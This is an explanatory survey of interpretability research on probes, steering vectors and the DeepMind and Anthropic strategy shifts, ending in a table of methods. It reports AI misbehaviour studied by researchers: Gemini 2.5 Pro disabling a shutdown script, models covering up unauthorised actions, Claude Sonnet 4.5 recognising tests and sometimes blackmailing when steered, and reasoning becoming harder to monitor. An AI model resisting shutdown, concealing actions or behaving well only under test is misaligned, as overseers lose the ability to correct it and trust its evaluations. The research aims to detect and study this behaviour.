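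In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of doing a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. One was an ordinary linear probe, and the other was a sparse probe that used only a few of an autoencoder's features. The researchers tested how well the probes generalised to new kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

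They expected the sparse probe to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks because it uses only a few meaningful features. A probe that reads thousands of activations is more likely to learn coincidences in its training examples, for instance that most of the harmful prompts are long.

The linear probes were nearly perfect, and the autoencoders did worse. Smith and colleagues concluded that linear probes work very well and take little compute, and the team gave lower priority to fundamental research on autoencoders.

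A second study reached a similar conclusion. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders at first looked promising for tasks such as spotting poor-quality datasets, but that simpler methods achieved similar results. Their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that probes on autoencoder features did not consistently beat simpler probes in difficult conditions. The researchers accept that autoencoders may be useful for other tasks. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies, so the second isn't a fully independent check.

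Both comparisons mostly concern cases where the researcher already knows what to look for. Nanda says autoencoders did worse than probes and steering at detecting or changing a known concept, but were "actually pretty great" at suggesting unexpected explanations.

### Google DeepMind's "pragmatic interpretability"

On 1 December 2025, DeepMind's team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that they were disappointed by progress towards that aim, in their own work and in other people's. Most existing methods also struggle when large models reason at length and use tools, which is the behaviour that now matters most. Nanda had already told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the field's goal was probably dead.

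Under the new approach, a project usually starts from a goal for future models, such as stopping them from behaving differently when they recognise a test. The researchers then choose a "proxy task", something they can measure on a current model that should track progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first, including rewriting the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering. They limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks. If it hasn't produced anything they can check by then, they drop it or extend it once.

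Their investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro needed only the first two of these methods. The model was solving mathematics problems on a computer that would shut down before the model had finished them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and let the computer shut down. To test this, they added to the prompt that the shutdown took absolute priority. Gemini then always complied, so they stopped without examining its activations.

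The test is fair because the explanation predicted the effect of a new prompt. But a mild preference for staying switched on that a clear order could override would have produced the same result. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to prevent the behaviour in this setting than about the motive.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that his team's main aim had been to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It mainly studies misbehaviour that doesn't appear in a model's reasoning and the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic research on how models think and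 generalise.

One reason is that reading a model's reasoning, which was enough in the Gemini case, may be getting less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

There are also more incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its instructions and surroundings led to the decision. These questions concern one event, so answering them doesn't require a full explanation of the model.

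Even research that takes 6 to 18 months is slow for a company that replaces Opus about every ten weeks, so much of it will help only with later models.

Neither team ran an experiment comparing the two strategies, which would be very hard to do. Their announcements are evidence of how experienced researchers now think their time is best used. That opinion deserves some weight because both teams had put a lot of work into the fuller aim.

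### What a narrow question can miss

A detector for known problems can't reveal a problem that nobody has thought of. A set of such detectors could therefore meet Amodei's target of reliably detecting most problems by 2027 only if developers already knew what most of the problems were. Broader tools are useful because they can find problems that developers didn't anticipate. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated from the model's activations led them to badly translated training data, which they hadn't set out to look for.

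Some discoveries also come from research that starts without a measurable goal. Nanda and colleagues describe a project, supervised by Lindsey and led by Christina Lu, that began with the vague question of what a chat model's "Assistant" character is. The team spent a month or two trying things out and eventually found that the direction accounting for the most variation in its data seemed to represent the Assistant. Practical tests, such as whether strengthening this direction makes a model harder to jailbreak, came only after that.

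Nanda and colleagues concede that the project might have failed if Lindsey's team had started by looking for a measurable task. But they think few others should copy the team's approach, because the team has early access to new models, where there is a good chance of finding something interesting, and is unusually good at judging which leads to follow.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical essay, argues that the narrower approach affects which research survives, because studying a model's internals takes extra work and the results must compete with those of methods that skip it. Researchers keep whatever wins, even if it does little to improve their understanding. The essay gives natural language autoencoders as an example of a tool that fails by both standards, partly because a reader can't trace which part of an activation led to a description.

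This objection would be stronger if most findings carried over from one model to the next without new work. Nanda and colleagues expect most findings about present models to have little direct use later, and they think this kind of safety research is valuable mainly for showing which methods work.

Tools do accumulate, though, and a team with three weeks to spare can download Gemma Scope 2, which it couldn't have built itself in that time. Gemma Scope 2 draws on years of work towards complete reverse-engineering, so the arguments for that aim apply mainly to what researchers should do between releases. DeepMind's team doesn't dispute that some researchers should pursue it, but calls it one bet among several and wants to judge it by what people can do with the results.

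### Whether a huge model has a short explanation

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that the fuller aim is achievable at all. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, which is at least a billion times smaller. They argue that if such a short description could capture what the model does, it should also be possible to make the model itself far smaller.

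A short description might cover the model's main patterns. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule of air. But a short description would leave out the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and these are often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field has a poor record. For example, saliency maps are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that led to a model's decision, but a 2020 study found that some maps barely changed when researchers set parts of the model to random values. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on another dataset it responded most strongly to quite different kinds. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, the study of multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla took months of intensive work and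 still gave only a partial explanation.

The argument from size applies to an explanation of the whole model. An explanation of one behaviour can be much shorter because it leaves out everything else the model does. DeepMind's account of why Gemini disabled the shutdown script fits in one sentence, and it correctly predicted what would happen when the researchers changed the prompt.

An explanation of a whole model could be useful even if it were too long for anyone to remember, provided a program could search it. Qwen3-32B's weights take up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes each. A 20-word description of each of its 3.3 million neuron poles would take up about 400 megabytes, which is 160 times smaller than the weights but 400,000 times longer than a one-kilobyte paragraph. This catalogue would be useful only if the descriptions were accurate. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*,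 Cammarata claims that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights.

Neither reply deals with the unusual cases. A catalogue of neurons doesn't describe how they interact on a strange input, and the explanation of Gemini's behaviour covers only one setting. In the tiny transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees of accuracy, the kind of trade-off Hendrycks and Hiscott describe. A team about to release a model shouldn't treat a short explanation as evidence about untested kinds of input.

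Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend an alternative called representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons, such as one for honesty, and strengthen or weaken them. Hendrycks has worked on this method. It resembles the steering that DeepMind's team recommends, so the two sides would give similar advice to a team with a deadline. They disagree more about how much effort the field should put into studying neurons and circuits.

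### Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests fell to 0%. The model was also much better than its predecessors at recognising when it was being tested, so Lindsey's team needed to know whether it would still behave well if it didn't recognise the tests. This mattered for the release because the 0% would mean little if the model behaved well only when it recognised a test.

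The obvious solution is to write more realistic tests, but that is difficult and gets harder as models improve. The researchers instead changed the model's activations while it took the existing tests. They ran it on two contrasting prompts, which Nanda paraphrases as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted the difference:

$$v = h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{user}} \qquad\qquad h' = h - \alpha v$$

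Here $h_{\text{test}}$ and $h_{\text{user}}$ are the activations on the two prompts, $v$ is the steering vector, $h$ is an activation during an alignment test, $h'$ is its new value and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Suppose each activation has only two numbers. If the test prompt gives (3, 1) and the real-user prompt gives (1, 1), the steering vector is (2, 0). With $\alpha = 1$, an activation of (2.5, 4) becomes (0.5, 4). Only the first number changes, because only the first number differed between the prompts.

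Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases with the steering vector subtracted. Nanda and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders did no better than this vector, although researchers had hoped they would provide cleaner directions for concepts. Making the vector takes only two runs of the model, so most of the work is repeating the tests and checking what the vector did.

The increase shows that the original score depended on something the vector changed. It is harder to show that this was awareness of being tested, because two prompts always differ in more than one way. Suppose the real-user prompt in the example was also less formal and gave (1, 0). The steering vector would then be (2, 1), and subtracting it would also change the model's formality. Nanda and colleagues say ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty of this kind of work.

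Researchers can look for side effects by subtracting unrelated vectors of the same length. If misbehaviour increases just as much, awareness probably isn't the explanation. They can also check that the steered model still does well on ordinary tasks, since general damage could make it behave badly too.

The choice of vector also affects the result. Several vectors completely stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning that it might be in a test, but did not lead it to blackmail anyone. The model may still have recognised the test without saying so, or it may have behaved well for other reasons. Researchers who tried many vectors and kept the one that caused the most misbehaviour would exaggerate the problem. Nanda and colleagues say that researchers should instead choose a vector by how well it suppresses awareness of being tested.

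Alignment tests put a model in situations that most users never create, so the 8% also doesn't predict how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. Even for the tests, it is a rough estimate. The steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the rate without any awareness could be higher, but side effects of the steering could have raised the measured rate.

A model that is aware of being tested may also look less safe than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes a study of models with high rates of "metagaming", which involves reasoning about what a test is meant to measure. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they gave the wrong rates. A developer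 therefore cannot assume that tests of the next model will err in the same direction as tests of Sonnet 4.5.

Before the release, Anthropic had good reason to doubt the 0% figure, although it didn't know the true rate. The investigation led to that conclusion without explaining how the model recognises tests.

### Matching the method to the question

The resource estimates below come mostly from the studies in this and earlier sections. Many of those studies used small models, so a team studying a frontier model should expect to need more. Each claim in the last column holds only if the model passes the check beside it.

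| Question | Method | Typical cost | Check required | Claim it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the model misbehave in this setting? | Read its reasoning, then edit the prompt | Mostly reading time, with no tools to train | Predict the effect of an edit before running it | This part of the prompt affects the behaviour in this setting |
| Does an input contain a known problem? | Linear probe | Labelled examples and one run of the model on each | Test on a different kind of input, and compare with a method that reads only the text | The probe catches this share of cases on inputs like those tested |
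| Does awareness of being tested affect the results? | Steering vector | Two runs to make the vector, then a repeat of every test | Try unrelated vectors of the same length, and test ordinary tasks | The results depend on something the vector changes |
| Is this answer likely to be wrong? | Counterfactual simulation | About ten times the computing of the original answer, once someone has found the mechanism | Compare with the model's confidence on unfamiliar inputs | This answer is more or less likely to be right than others |
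| What have we overlooked? | Natural language autoencoder | At least 576 H100 hours for a 27-billion-weight model, then 90 seconds to read each description | Confirm each important claim by another method | This possibility is worth investigating |
| Why did the model choose this token? | Attribution graph | Four to eight hours per success, once transcoders exist | Intervene on the original model | These features contributed to this token on this prompt |
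| Which parts produce this behaviour? | Circuit discovery | Seconds to hours of computing on GPT-2 small, then a day to several months of interpretation | Test reworded prompts, and look for backup parts | These parts are enough to produce the behaviour on these prompts |
| What changed since the last version? | Crosscoder | Training, then about 53 hours to describe 3,176 features | Confirm that the features are new and affect the output | These features account for part of the change |
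| How often will the model fail in ordinary use? | Random testing, without internals | 3,000 clean tests for a limit of one in a thousand | Confirm that the tests resemble real use | The failure rate is below this limit, with 95% confidence |
| How does the whole model work? | Full account | Unknown, because nobody has completed one | None agreed | None in time for the release |
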